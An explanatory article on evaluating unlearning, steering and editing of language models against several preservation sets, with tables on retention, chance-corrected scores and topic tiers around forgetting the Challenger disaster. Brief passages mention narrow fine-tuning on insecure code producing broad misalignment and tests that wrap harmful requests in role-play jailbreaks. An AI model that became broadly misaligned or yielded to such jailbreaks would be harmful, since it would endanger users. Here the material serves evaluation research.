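# How to evaluate a selective behavior change against several preservation sets

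## What is a selective behavior change, and why test it on more than one preservation set?

A selective behavior change is a deliberate modification of a trained AI model that changes its behavior on some inputs and preserves it on all others. Privacy or copyright law may require a company to make a language model stop reproducing certain texts, a safety team may want to remove knowledge that helps people build weapons, and an operator may want shorter answers or a corrected fact. The cleanest way to remove something would be to retrain the model from scratch without the offending data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and judged retraining impractical for large models, so developers work on the finished model instead. Any deliberate change to the finished model is an intervention, whether it alters the weights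 (the numbers the model learned in training) or the model's internal activity while it runs.

Suppose we want a model to forget the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and keep everything else. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) turned this request into a test in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They broke the disaster into 25 separate facts and wrote questions about each, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Questions like these form the target set, the inputs on which behavior should change. Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, call it the forget set. Listing what the model should keep is harder, because nobody can list everything. The model should still know the year Challenger first flew, since that fact concerns the spacecraft and not the accident. It should also know about the loss of the shuttle Columbia,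 the depth of the Challenger Deep, Usain Bolt's time over 100 meters and the year of Julius Caesar's death.

Evaluators therefore work with samples. In weight editing, which rewrites single facts in a model's weights, developers typically draw a set of queries from a background corpus such as Wikipedia. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, set out the general objective, the procedure then minimizes

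(loss on the facts to change) + λ × (loss on the sampled queries),

where λ fixes how much the second part counts. The sampled queries stand in for everything the model does apart from the edit. A keep set is any such sample of inputs on which behavior should stay as it was; other common names are retain set and preservation set. An intervention is selective if it achieves the intended change on the target set with little loss on the keep sets. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, split this into efficacy, which is success on the target, and specificity, which is the absence of other changes. Some authors write "locality" or "selectivity" where Goyal and Daumé write "specificity".

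### How interventions work and what sets their strength

Gradient ascent, which *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts among the most fundamental unlearning methods, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the target texts less probable instead of more. It minimizes the average of log p(s; θ) over the target texts s, where p(s; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to s. This logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. The weights can drift far from their trained values and general ability suffers badly, as *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by adding a penalty, λ times the ordinary training loss on a keep set. Negative preference optimization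 (NPO) scales each adjustment by a factor that shrinks as training goes on. The strength of the intervention depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the number of steps, and the penalty weight λ, where a larger λ makes the intervention gentler.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. As a text passes through the model, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that goes with a behavior, commonly by averaging the activations for prompts that express the behavior and subtracting the average for prompts that suppress it. While the model writes, they add a multiple of that direction to the activations h of one layer:

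h′ = h + α · n̄ · v

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, where v is the direction, n̄ adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer, and α is the strength. Too large an α yields degenerate text, so Ong and colleagues had to find a safe range of α for each behavior before they could measure anything else. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews work by Soo and colleagues, who likewise found that low steering strengths changed behavior while preserving capabilities, and that performance fell further as strength increased.

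Task-vector subtraction takes a detour. The developer first trains a copy of the model on the very material it should forget, so that the copy knows it better than the original does. The difference between the weights of the copy and those of the original is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

θ_new = θ − c · (θ_copy − θ)

Setting c = 0 changes nothing, and a larger c removes more. In *SAGE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that the direction of a weight change determines which behavior changes, and its length determines how strongly. They add that unlearning with a single task vector is sensitive to the choice of scale.

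Narrow fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, and the learning rate and number of steps again control its strength. It is on the list because its side effects can extend well beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write computer code with security holes and found a broad range of concerning behavior unrelated to coding. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the training on 12 open-source models and saw the effect consistently in only two.

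A strength sweep runs one intervention at several intensities, and the operating point is the setting a developer picks for use or comparison. The choice matters because the same method can look harmless at one setting and very damaging at the next.

### Notation

Let T be the target effect, the share of the intended change that the intervention achieved on the target set. T = 0 means that nothing changed there and T = 1 that the change is complete. For a removal, a simple definition is

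T = 1 − (target-set score after) / (target-set score before).

Suppose that an evaluator has k keep sets and numbers them 1 to k. The retention on keep set i is performance after the intervention relative to performance before it:

Rᵢ = (score after on keep set i) / (score before on keep set i).

A retention of 1 means no loss, and values can be slightly above 1 because scores fluctuate. The result of an evaluation is the vector (T, R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ). A perfect intervention would give (1, 1, …, 1), and an untouched model gives (0, 1, …, 1). Results between these two have no obvious order, which causes much of the difficulty in judging selectivity.

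### Why the target effect is uninformative alone

Destroying all of a model's abilities also removes the one its developers wanted gone. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with a small mathematics model in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*. They used gradient ascent on all the weights to make the model worse at counting and probability, geometry and number theory. Their keep sets were problems from other categories of the same collection, MATH, and a separate collection of school-level word problems, GSM8K. The table shows how many problems the model solved after 50 steps at each learning rate, with T and the retentions worked out from those counts.

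| Learning rate | Target problems (of 150) | T | Other MATH problems (of 200) | R₁ | GSM8K problems (of 256) | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | – | 77 | – | 188 | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 0.07 | 80 | 1.04 | 184 | 0.98 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 | 0.51 | 56 | 0.73 | 172 | 0.91 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.09 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ and above | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

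The bottom two rows have perfect T scores, yet the model in the last row cannot solve a single problem. Raising the learning rate only slightly, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁶, turns a partial success into a badly damaged model, while T keeps rising. The row for 5 × 10⁻⁶ also gives an early sign that the measured damage may depend on the keep set, since the model lost about 27% of its former score on the other MATH problems and about 9% on GSM8K. Both losses are statistically distinguishable from zero, but with samples of this size their margins of error overlap.

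If the intervention is meant to teach a skill, a ruined model will fail on the target set too, so the damage will show up in T. But T can still miss nearly everything else of interest. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps while training them on insecure code, and compared each copy with a twin trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the copy at step 8 of 40 had 93% of the final insecure-coding skill and showed no significant loss of alignment. By the end of training, the model had gained the remaining 7% and scored about three points worse than its twin on a ten-point alignment scale.

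### Why one keep set is not enough

Damage from a behavior change does not spread evenly, so a loss in one area may not show up in another. A single broad test of knowledge or reasoning would be the easiest to add alongside T, but it could miss such losses.

Peleg and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, forget the Challenger disaster, with training questions modeled on an earlier, coarser benchmark. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions went from 86% to 85%, a retention of 0.99, so an evaluator who used only that preservation set would have reported almost no side effects. But on questions about the shuttle Challenger that did not concern the disaster, accuracy fell from 44% to 16%, a retention of 0.36. On questions that copied the wording of the target questions but asked about unrelated people and things, it fell from 36% to 26%, a retention of 0.72.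 The model knew less than half of the shuttle facts to begin with, so each lost answer lowers retention more, but this cannot reasonably explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.36.

The damage also differs between methods. After unlearning the same data with JensUn, the same model answered none of the shuttle questions correctly but kept its full 36% on questions about closely related topics, where NPO had reduced it to about 21%. Some losses appeared on questions few people would think to test. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model answered correctly. After unlearning on the coarser data with any method they illustrate except their own, it gave a wrong answer or gibberish, apparently because the word had occurred in training only among things to forget.

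The arithmetic of a weight change partly explains why the harm varies between inputs. A layer with weights W turns activations x into Wx. After an intervention adds Δ to the weights, the layer outputs Wx + Δx. The intervention's effect on an input depends on Δx, which can be large for one input and close to zero for another, so the overall size of Δ is a poor guide to the harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking finished unlearning updates and shrinking only the components that acted strongly on activations from a small sample of retained data. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, average retention rose by 26.3% without weakening forgetting. This result fits the idea that much of the damage comes from a limited part of an update and affects particular inputs.

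The side effects of steering are similarly uneven across behaviors. Ong and colleagues steered around fifty behaviors, one at a time, in each of three open models and scored the output on 67 behaviors every time. In between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested, steering one behavior significantly shifted the other. The typical shift was modest, about a quarter of a point or less on a scale from 1 to 4, but the number of behaviors affected varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative shifted 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent shifted nine. An evaluator who checks only two or three behaviors after steering could easily pick ones that did not change.

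### Three interventions with the same target effect

Using several keep sets reduces the blind spots, but an intervention that does better on one set may do worse on another. For example, suppose three interventions, P, Q and R, all answer the Challenger request, and their developers have tuned the strength of each until T = 0.90, so that none has an advantage on the target. (Zhang and colleagues do something similar with real updates when they choose the final scale on held-out target data.) An evaluator then measures retention on an adjacent set, which is close to the target in topic, on a related-behavior set, and on a general-ability set such as a broad knowledge test. R without a subscript always means the intervention, while R₁, R₂ and R₃ are retentions.

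| Intervention | T | R₁, adjacent set | R₂, related-behavior set | R₃, general-ability set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

All three removed the same share of the target knowledge from the same model. P resembles the NPO result above, leaving general ability almost intact but removing more than half of the model's performance on topics adjacent to the target. Q does less harm to adjacent topics but lowers performance by about a quarter on every keep set. R comes second on every keep set. Which one looks most selective therefore depends on the keep set. An evaluator with only the general-ability set would rank them P, R, Q, while one with only the adjacent set would rank them Q, R, P. A space museum that wants its visitors' questions answered would find P nearly useless, while a bank that uses the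 model to summarize contracts might never notice a change.

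## Which kinds of preservation set are there, and where does the target end?

The museum and the bank would each want a keep set close to their own use of the model. Evaluators can choose from at least nine kinds. Several factual questions in the table come from SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), the test collection that Peleg and colleagues built for the Challenger request and three others. The examples about refusal come from Goyal and Daumé, who studied steering against overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

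| Keep set | Sample input | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Same entity, another fact | What material covered the nose cap of the Challenger orbiter? | The model has lost the spacecraft along with the accident |
| Neighboring topics at graded distance | In what year did a fire kill the crew of Apollo 1? | The loss spreads to related events |
| Same sentence form | What was the official name of Apollo 11's landing site? | The model fails on any question worded like a target question |
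| Shared words | How deep is the Challenger Deep, in feet? | A single word from the target sets off the change |
| Benign question in a target-related context | Who piloted Challenger's last flight, and what is the capital of France? | The model treats everything in the prompt as part of the target |
| Related behavior that must survive | A request for bomb-making instructions, which the model should refuse | Fewer needless refusals come with fewer necessary ones |
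| The same behavior under shifted conditions | The same request, wrapped in a role-play about an all-powerful character | Refusal survives only for plainly worded requests |
| General ability | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | Knowledge or reasoning declines across the board |
| Fluency | Explain why water matters to human life | The text becomes repetitive or incoherent |

Damage can spread through meaning, from the accident to the shuttle and on to other shuttles, or through surface resemblance. Any rule that separates the target examples from the rest can lower the unlearning loss. If every training question that begins "How many seconds after" belongs to the target, the model may learn to fail on all such questions, including the one about Usain Bolt's sprint time. It may also learn to react to the word "Challenger", as apparently happened with the question about the word's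 repeated letter. Peleg and colleagues observed this in RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations on target texts in a random direction. After training on the coarser data, the model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" and ignored the word in lower case.

The mixed prompt about the pilot and the capital of France has had less attention. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers combined target and keep questions in one prompt after unlearning. The model either claimed to know neither answer or gave both correctly. Failing the keep question is damage to the keep set, and answering the target question means that the target knowledge is still there. An evaluator who asks the two questions separately could miss either problem.

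General ability and fluency also need separate tests, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write badly. The small Llama model from the Challenger experiments scored 58.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 57.9% after unlearning with the PDU method at one learning rate. But when a judge model compared free-form answers from before and after unlearning, the unlearned model's win rate was only 21.5%, counting ties as half a win. Equal quality would give 50%.

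### How SUITE grades distance from the target

Peleg and colleagues sorted topics into 16 tiers, from 0 (closest) to 15 (most distant). Tier 0 covers the space shuttle Challenger, excluding the disaster. The next tiers are the loss of Columbia (1), the Apollo 1 fire (2), the Chernobyl nuclear disaster (3) and the Apollo 13 mission (4). Later tiers include Voyager 2's flyby of Uranus (5), the Hindenburg disaster (8), the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (10) and the International Space Station (15).

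This ranking mixes several kinds of closeness. Columbia shares its type of vehicle and type of accident with Challenger. Chernobyl was unrelated to spaceflight but was a technological disaster of the same year, and Voyager 2 passed Uranus days before Challenger was lost. The first Moon landing, in tier 14, ranks as more distant than an airship fire in 1937. A language model proposed the tiers and the researchers corrected them by hand, so a tier number reflects a judgment about topics and does not measure how the model under test stores them. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a developer changing a particular model could use that model to find the relevant neighbors.

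Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for evaluation. Tiers 11 to 15 have 25 each, all for evaluation, for a total of 400 evaluation questions. Under the generation instructions, neither the question nor the answer may contain the target's name or a direct synonym. Every question must also name its subject, specify the unit for the answer and have one correct answer of no more than four words. These rules make it less likely that an answer changes after an intervention because the question was ambiguous, without any loss of knowledge.

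A language model writes questions of the same sentence form by keeping the wording of a target question and swapping the people, things and places, so that the two questions differ almost only in content. For example, a question about the official mission code of Challenger's last flight becomes one about the official name of Apollo 11's landing site. An answer such as "73 seconds" must become another plain figure. The training part of the Challenger collection contains 75 of these same-form questions, along with 275 questions from the tiers, 50 on general knowledge and 50 with shared words (five for each of ten phrases from the target).

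SUITE tests for the target facts in many forms, including French, scrambled word order, numbers in place of letters, and role-play, but its evaluation uses the keep questions only in their plain form. It would therefore not detect a model that can still name the year of Challenger's first flight when asked in English but fails when asked in French.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé make such shifts in conditions part of their definition of specificity, which has three parts:

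- General specificity is the preservation of fluency and of performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity is the preservation of properties closely related to the target, which they call control properties.
- Robust specificity is the preservation of those control properties when the inputs change in kind, for example under an adversarial attack.

In their case study, the intended change is that the model complies with harmless requests it used to refuse, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The control property is its refusal of harmful requests. They measure general specificity with MMLU, GSM8K and a fluency score. For control specificity, they use harmful requests from the same collection that supplied examples for building the intervention. For robust specificity, they put jailbreaks in front of such requests, meaning texts that people write to get around a model's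 safeguards. Each result is a difference,

Δ = m(M′) − m(M),

where M is the original model, M′ is the steered model and m is a score on which higher is better. A large negative Δ therefore means damage.

A test of robust specificity checks whether control properties hold up under shifted conditions. It is easy to confuse with a more common test, which checks whether the target effect still appears on new kinds of input. An intervention could pass the more common test by making the model comply with every harmless request in a new dataset, and still leave the model open to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that eight checked general specificity in some way, five of them only by checking that the text was coherent. Two tested a control property, and none tested whether it held up under shifted conditions.

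A control set also differs from SUITE's tier 0 in the behavior it tests. After the Challenger request, the model should answer questions about the shuttle just as it did before. A model steered against overrefusal should still refuse harmful requests, even though the intervention pushes it toward compliance. The model must then behave in opposite ways on target and keep-set requests that may look much alike, so a small error in the intervention can make it treat a request from one set as if it belonged to the other.

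SUITE distinguishes topic and wording much more finely, but it lacks the related behavior and shifted keep questions that Goyal and Daumé's scheme includes. Their scheme does not grade distance from the target. Combining the two would cover every row of the table except the mixed prompt.

### Facts that follow from the target

So far, we have assumed that an evaluator can tell which inputs belong to the target. Bushipaka and colleagues illustrate the usual expectation with Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. After unlearning, the model should no longer connect Varchi with Florence, but it should keep everything else it knows about the city. They checked this on a similar case, the bookseller Adrienne Monnier and Paris, by generating three basic questions about Paris. But a request for a list of historians born in Florence is also about the city, and a complete answer would include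 Varchi.

The Challenger request has the same problem. NASA built the shuttle Endeavour to replace Challenger, and a question about why it did so could easily end up in a keep set about space shuttles. A model that doesn't know about the accident would have no reason to think NASA needed a replacement, so this answer should change too if the intervention works. In weight editing, the answer should often change to something specific. If an edit gives a company a new chief executive, the question of where its chief executive went to university has a new correct answer, and a keep set with the old answer would count the new one as damage.

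In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) require that no question in an adjacent set depend on information that the intervention should remove. If a question does depend on such information, worse performance on that question is intended.

Breaking this rule can reverse a comparison. Suppose the original model answers all 25 questions in an adjacent set, and three of them follow from the target. An intervention that removes all the target knowledge and damages nothing else will fail those three, so its retention is 22/25 = 0.88. A shallow intervention that only blocks direct questions about the accident will keep all 25, so its retention is 1.00. If the target set contains only direct questions, both interventions have T = 1, and the shallow one appears more selective although it removed less.

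A target set can also include facts that should be preserved. LKF, the earlier benchmark on which Peleg and colleagues modeled their coarser data, has 20 target questions about the Challenger disaster. One is about which NASA center is responsible for the space shuttle program, a fact that Peleg and colleagues would keep. If the original model answers all 20, an intervention that removes the other 19 facts and keeps this one can reach only T = 0.95. To reach T = 1, it would have to remove this fact too.

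### How the keep sets define the target

In some of these cases, the request may determine where the target ends. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) studies requests to remove everything a model knows about a person, as someone might demand under European privacy law. No fact about that person can then be in a keep set, so the closest permissible questions concern other people. For each of 20 targets, the paper uses ten neighbors, who are people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's page and are among the most viewed. Some targets share neighbors, so there are 144 different people. General instructions and eight standard benchmarks serve as more distant keep sets.

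Bushipaka and colleagues object to counting pages as neighbors only if they link to each other. Varchi's page links to the page on Florence, which does not link back, so this rule would exclude Florence even though unlearning is likely to affect it. Restricting neighbors to people would also exclude it.

One of SUITE's other requests concerns Steve Jobs's illness, and its tier 0 covers his biography and career. If a model forgets which company Jobs co-founded, SUITE would count this as damage. The same lost answer would count as success if the request were to remove everything about Jobs, because the question would then belong to the target instead of the keep set.

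The keep sets often define where the target ends more precisely than the request does. An intervention can change anything that no keep set covers without lowering its score, so the evaluation's effective target is the target set plus everything the keep sets leave out. Peleg and colleagues write that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". For example, the 77 keep questions in LKF's Challenger part cover Apollo 11, Sputnik, Columbia and other missions, but none is about Challenger's earlier flights or its construction. The request is to forget only the disaster, but a model that has forgotten the entire spacecraft can score as well on this benchmark as one that has done what was requested.

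### Two hard cases

Most readers know some people and organizations only because of the Challenger accident. A natural way to decide whether a fact about them, or about the shuttle itself, belongs to the target is to ask whether it would still be true if the accident had never happened. Challenger's nose cap would have been made of the same material, so that fact belongs in a keep set. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, would not have existed, so facts about its work belong to the target. William Rogers, who led it, had been US secretary of state more than a decade earlier, so that fact should be preserved.

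It is harder to decide which facts about the crew to preserve. Judith Resnik, who died on Challenger, had flown on the shuttle Discovery in 1984, and that flight would have happened without the accident. But much of what people have written about Resnik exists because of the accident, and a model that had never read any of it might well not know about the 1984 flight. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the intervention should preserve what was true regardless of the accident or what the model would have learned had the accident not happened. The first standard puts the question about Discovery in a keep set, while under the second, losing that knowledge could be a legitimate result.

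Peleg and colleagues avoid the problem in their questions of the same sentence form by excluding the commission, the crew and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, even from questions unrelated to the disaster. A successful intervention therefore doesn't lower the score on this set, but the set also doesn't check whether knowledge of Resnik's earlier flight is preserved. An evaluator who considers such facts important could report them separately, without counting them toward T or any retention score. Even at tier 0, Peleg and colleagues find it hard to say exactly where the disaster ends and the shuttle begins.

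Dangerous knowledge raises a different difficulty, since we can't define the target by imagining that a single event never happened. WMDP is a benchmark for removing knowledge that could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. To test for damage to related knowledge, Ataee and Triantafillou use the sections of MMLU on virology, college biology and computer security. These subjects are a sensible choice because they are close to the target, but for the same reason they may overlap with it. For example, medical students learn how a virus enters a cell, but someone planning harm would need to understand it too.

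If virology is in the keep set, the request is to remove only what goes beyond textbook knowledge; otherwise, the model may lose textbook virology too. A drop in the virology score is therefore damage in the first case and possibly part of the intended effect in the second. A hospital would presumably insist on keeping virology, while the operator of a public chatbot might accept some loss of it for a wider margin of safety. Someone has to make this choice question by question, because the label "virology" does not show which questions depend on the material to be removed. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that no measurement on the model can replace this step.

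The two cases support the idea that keep sets define the target, but only up to a point. An evaluator can move the target's boundary by adding or removing questions, and the results will change accordingly. But the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the new boundary matches what the developer or the public wanted.

### When is an adjacent set valid?

Ataee and Triantafillou propose three criteria for an adjacent set. One is independence from the removed information. Another is headroom, meaning that the original model must score high enough on the set for a loss to be visible. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 0.25. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.775 on the biology questions next to WMDP, so it could lose about 0.53 before reaching that level. Zephyr-7B-β starts at 0.525 and could lose only about 0.28. If it had started at 0.25, unlearning could have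 destroyed all its knowledge of the subject without lowering the expected score.

SUITE's questions are open-ended, so guessing rarely helps, but accuracy has more room to fall in some tiers than in others. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly answers 44% of the evaluation questions in tier 0, 33% in tiers 1 to 10 and 65% in tiers 11 to 15, which cover the most distant topics. An evaluator who compares losses across tiers should keep these different starting points in mind.

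The remaining criterion is evidence that the set is closer to the target than generic text. One check uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In the WMDP data, the average similarity between target and adjacent texts is 0.101, compared with 0.008 between adjacent texts and generic Wikipedia articles. All four collections that Ataee and Triantafillou examined pass this check.

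They then look inside the model. For each weight θᵢ they compute

Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where L is the model's loss on a text. A high Fᵢ means that the loss on these texts is sensitive to that weight. They take the k weights with the highest values for each set of texts and calculate

M = (share in common between target and adjacent) − (share in common between target and generic).

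A positive M suggests the model relies on more of the same weights for the target and the adjacent set. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP with k = 100,000, M is 0.119, so the target shares about 12 percentage points more of its most sensitive weights with the adjacent texts than with generic ones. Across two models, four collections and three values of k, M was positive in 20 of 24 comparisons.

All four exceptions come from MUSE-Books, where the target and adjacent texts are both set in the Harry Potter universe. They are the closest pair in meaning among the four collections, with a similarity of 0.354, but in Zephyr-7B-β, M is negative for every k. A model can handle texts that are close in meaning with largely different weights, and an intervention may then spare the adjacent set simply because of that difference. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore treat high retention on MUSE-Books as weaker evidence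 of selectivity than the same result on WMDP. They would rebuild an adjacent set that fails the check on meaning, but they regard M as a diagnostic and set no minimum for it, so a set with a negative M can still be valid.

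## How is damage measured so that different sets can be compared?

Accuracy on shuttle questions, a refusal rate and a measure of fluency have different starting points and floors. An evaluator has to convert them to a common scale before comparing how much an intervention harmed each one, and the choice of conversion can determine which appears most harmed. When Peleg and colleagues applied gradient difference to the Challenger request, using the coarser training data, the small Llama model lost almost the same number of points on two very different preservation sets.

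| Keep set | Before | After | Raw loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.0% | 64.0% | 22.0 points | 0.74 |
| Nearby topics (tiers 1 to 5) | 36.0% | 13.6% | 22.4 points | 0.38 |

The raw loss is the number of additional wrong answers, about 22 per 100 questions on either set. Measured by retention, the damage was far greater on the nearby topics. To predict complaints, a company needs to know the raw loss and how often its users ask such questions. Retention is usually better for judging selectivity, because a model that starts at 36% accuracy can lose only 36 points.

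### The ratio above chance

The plain ratio has a weakness on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still scores g by guessing (0.25 with four options). Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

s = K + (1 − K) · g, and therefore K = (s − g) / (1 − g).

Dividing K after the intervention by K before it removes the factor 1 − g and leaves the ratio above chance:

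C = (after − g) / (before − g).

A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing. The next table uses the baseline scores of Zephyr-7B-β and Llama-3.1-8B on biology questions close in topic to WMDP. The drop of 0.125 is hypothetical.

| Before | After | Raw loss | Loss as a share of the score | Loss as a share of the room above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.125 | 24% | 45% |
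| 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.125 | 16% | 24% |

The same raw loss costs the weaker model almost half of what it knew and the stronger one about a quarter.

If scores aren't corrected for chance, a ruined model can look partly intact. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove facts about five historical topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Afterwards the model answered none of the keep questions on related topics, and its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The plain ratio of the new score to the old is still 0.39, but it drops to −0.05 when chance is subtracted from both scores. RMU left the model at 49.6%, which gives a plain ratio of 0.83 and a corrected ratio of 0.71.

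The denominator of a published retention figure therefore needs checking. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports general performance as a percentage of the original model's. On Qwen3-8B, its method kept 95.8%, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent on all weights. Several of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model that only guessed would still keep a good part of its score. On a four-option test with an original score of 0.70, the same results would mean keeping 93% and 80% of the score above chance, which widens the gap from about 8 percentage points to 13.

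Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, subtract the chance score of 0.25 from a model's score and divide by 1 − 0.25, regardless of what the original model scored. The result, K, estimates the share of answers the model knows, not the share it kept. An unchanged model that scored 0.775 would therefore get a K of 0.70 rather than 1. K works for comparing methods on one model, but differences in K between models reflect both damage and original ability.

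The ratio above chance, C, is based on the assumption that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, but models can often rule out an option or two. Division also magnifies noise. An error of 0.02 in the later score becomes 0.07 in C when the baseline is 0.525, and 0.04 when it is 0.775. If the baseline barely exceeds chance, C means very little, so evaluators should publish the raw scores beside it. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely succeeds, g is close to zero and C is nearly equal to R.

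### Comparing with the original model or a retrained one

In all these formulas, "before" refers to the original model, which is the wrong reference for some requests. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that are usually both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and its reference is a model trained from scratch on all the other data. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behavior, and its reference is a model that never saw any example of it. In the paper's illustration, a shape classifier has to forget one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, it still recognizes the two circles because the remaining data contain many other circles.

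The choice of reference model affects what counts as damage on a keep set. Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on topics near the target, while a model retrained without the target data and the unlearned model both score 0.74. Retention is 0.93 against the original and 1.00 against the retrained model. If the request is to delete someone's data, the retrained model is the right reference, since the missing 0.06 came from data the developer had to remove anyway. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", applies the same reasoning to capabilities. Unlearning should not suppress a capability that the retrained model has, and a capability that the retrained model lacks is a sign of remaining influence from the deleted data. An unlearned model that still scored 0.80 might not have forgotten enough. Because deviations in both directions matter, the absolute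 gap to the reference is a more suitable measure than a ratio. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, use the accuracy gap to a retrained model in this way for image classifiers.

Using a retrained model as the reference would also settle how to treat Judith Resnik's 1984 flight, because the standard would be what a model learns when its training data contains no text about the accident.

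The original model is the right reference when a developer promises users that everything else will work as before. It is normally also the reference for steering and weight edits, which have no set of training examples to leave out. Dangerous knowledge is harder to choose a reference for, because a model retrained without a list of hazardous documents could learn the same things from others, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to find every example of a behavior. The original model is then the practical choice for the keep sets. For narrow fine-tuning, a twin model trained on harmless data, like the one Schreiber and Goldstein used, helps to separate the effect of the content from the effect of further training.

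Retraining also gives a different model each time, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. The reference is therefore a range of models, and a difference smaller than their spread is not evidence of damage. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes an audit with a retrained reference and independent repeats for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed. The audit used small and mid-sized open models, which made this much retraining feasible. For larger models, *Position* would allow the best available substitute if the evaluator states what it is.

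### Choosing a metric for each set

Even with the right formula and reference, damage can go undetected if the metric is unsuitable. Singh and colleagues compared several unlearning methods on the five historical topics using four measures. In the table, a higher repetitiveness score means more varied text, and a win rate of 0.50 again means that free-form answers are as good as the original model's. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

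| Model | MMLU | Related keep questions | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% | 60.1% | 637 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO | 57.7% | 50.4% | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 49.6% | 59.1% | 618 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 57.7% | 56.0% | 625 | 0.48 |

SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score, but SimNPO's free-form answers are far worse. To score MMLU, the evaluator checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write a sentence, so it can score well even if it produces mostly repetition in response to open questions. RMU has the lowest MMLU score of the three methods but the highest accuracy on related questions. Singh and colleagues report MMLU mainly for comparison with older work and do not recommend it as a measure of usefulness.

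Many benchmarks score free-form answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. It therefore gives low scores to correct answers that are worded differently and high scores to wrong answers that copy the phrasing. Singh and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed poorly with human judgments on 360 queries, while a language model acting as judge agreed with them almost perfectly. For factual keep sets, whether general or adjacent, short open-ended questions scored by such a judge are probably the best default.

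Perplexity is a common measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word), so a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. Ataee and Triantafillou measure perplexity on fixed texts and divide the value after unlearning by the value before. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was about 100 on texts adjacent to the WMDP target and 1.0 on generic text. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a ratio of 100 can't be read as a 99% loss. The logarithm of the ratio is the rise in average loss, which is easier to compare across texts but still isn't on the same scale as a loss of accuracy.

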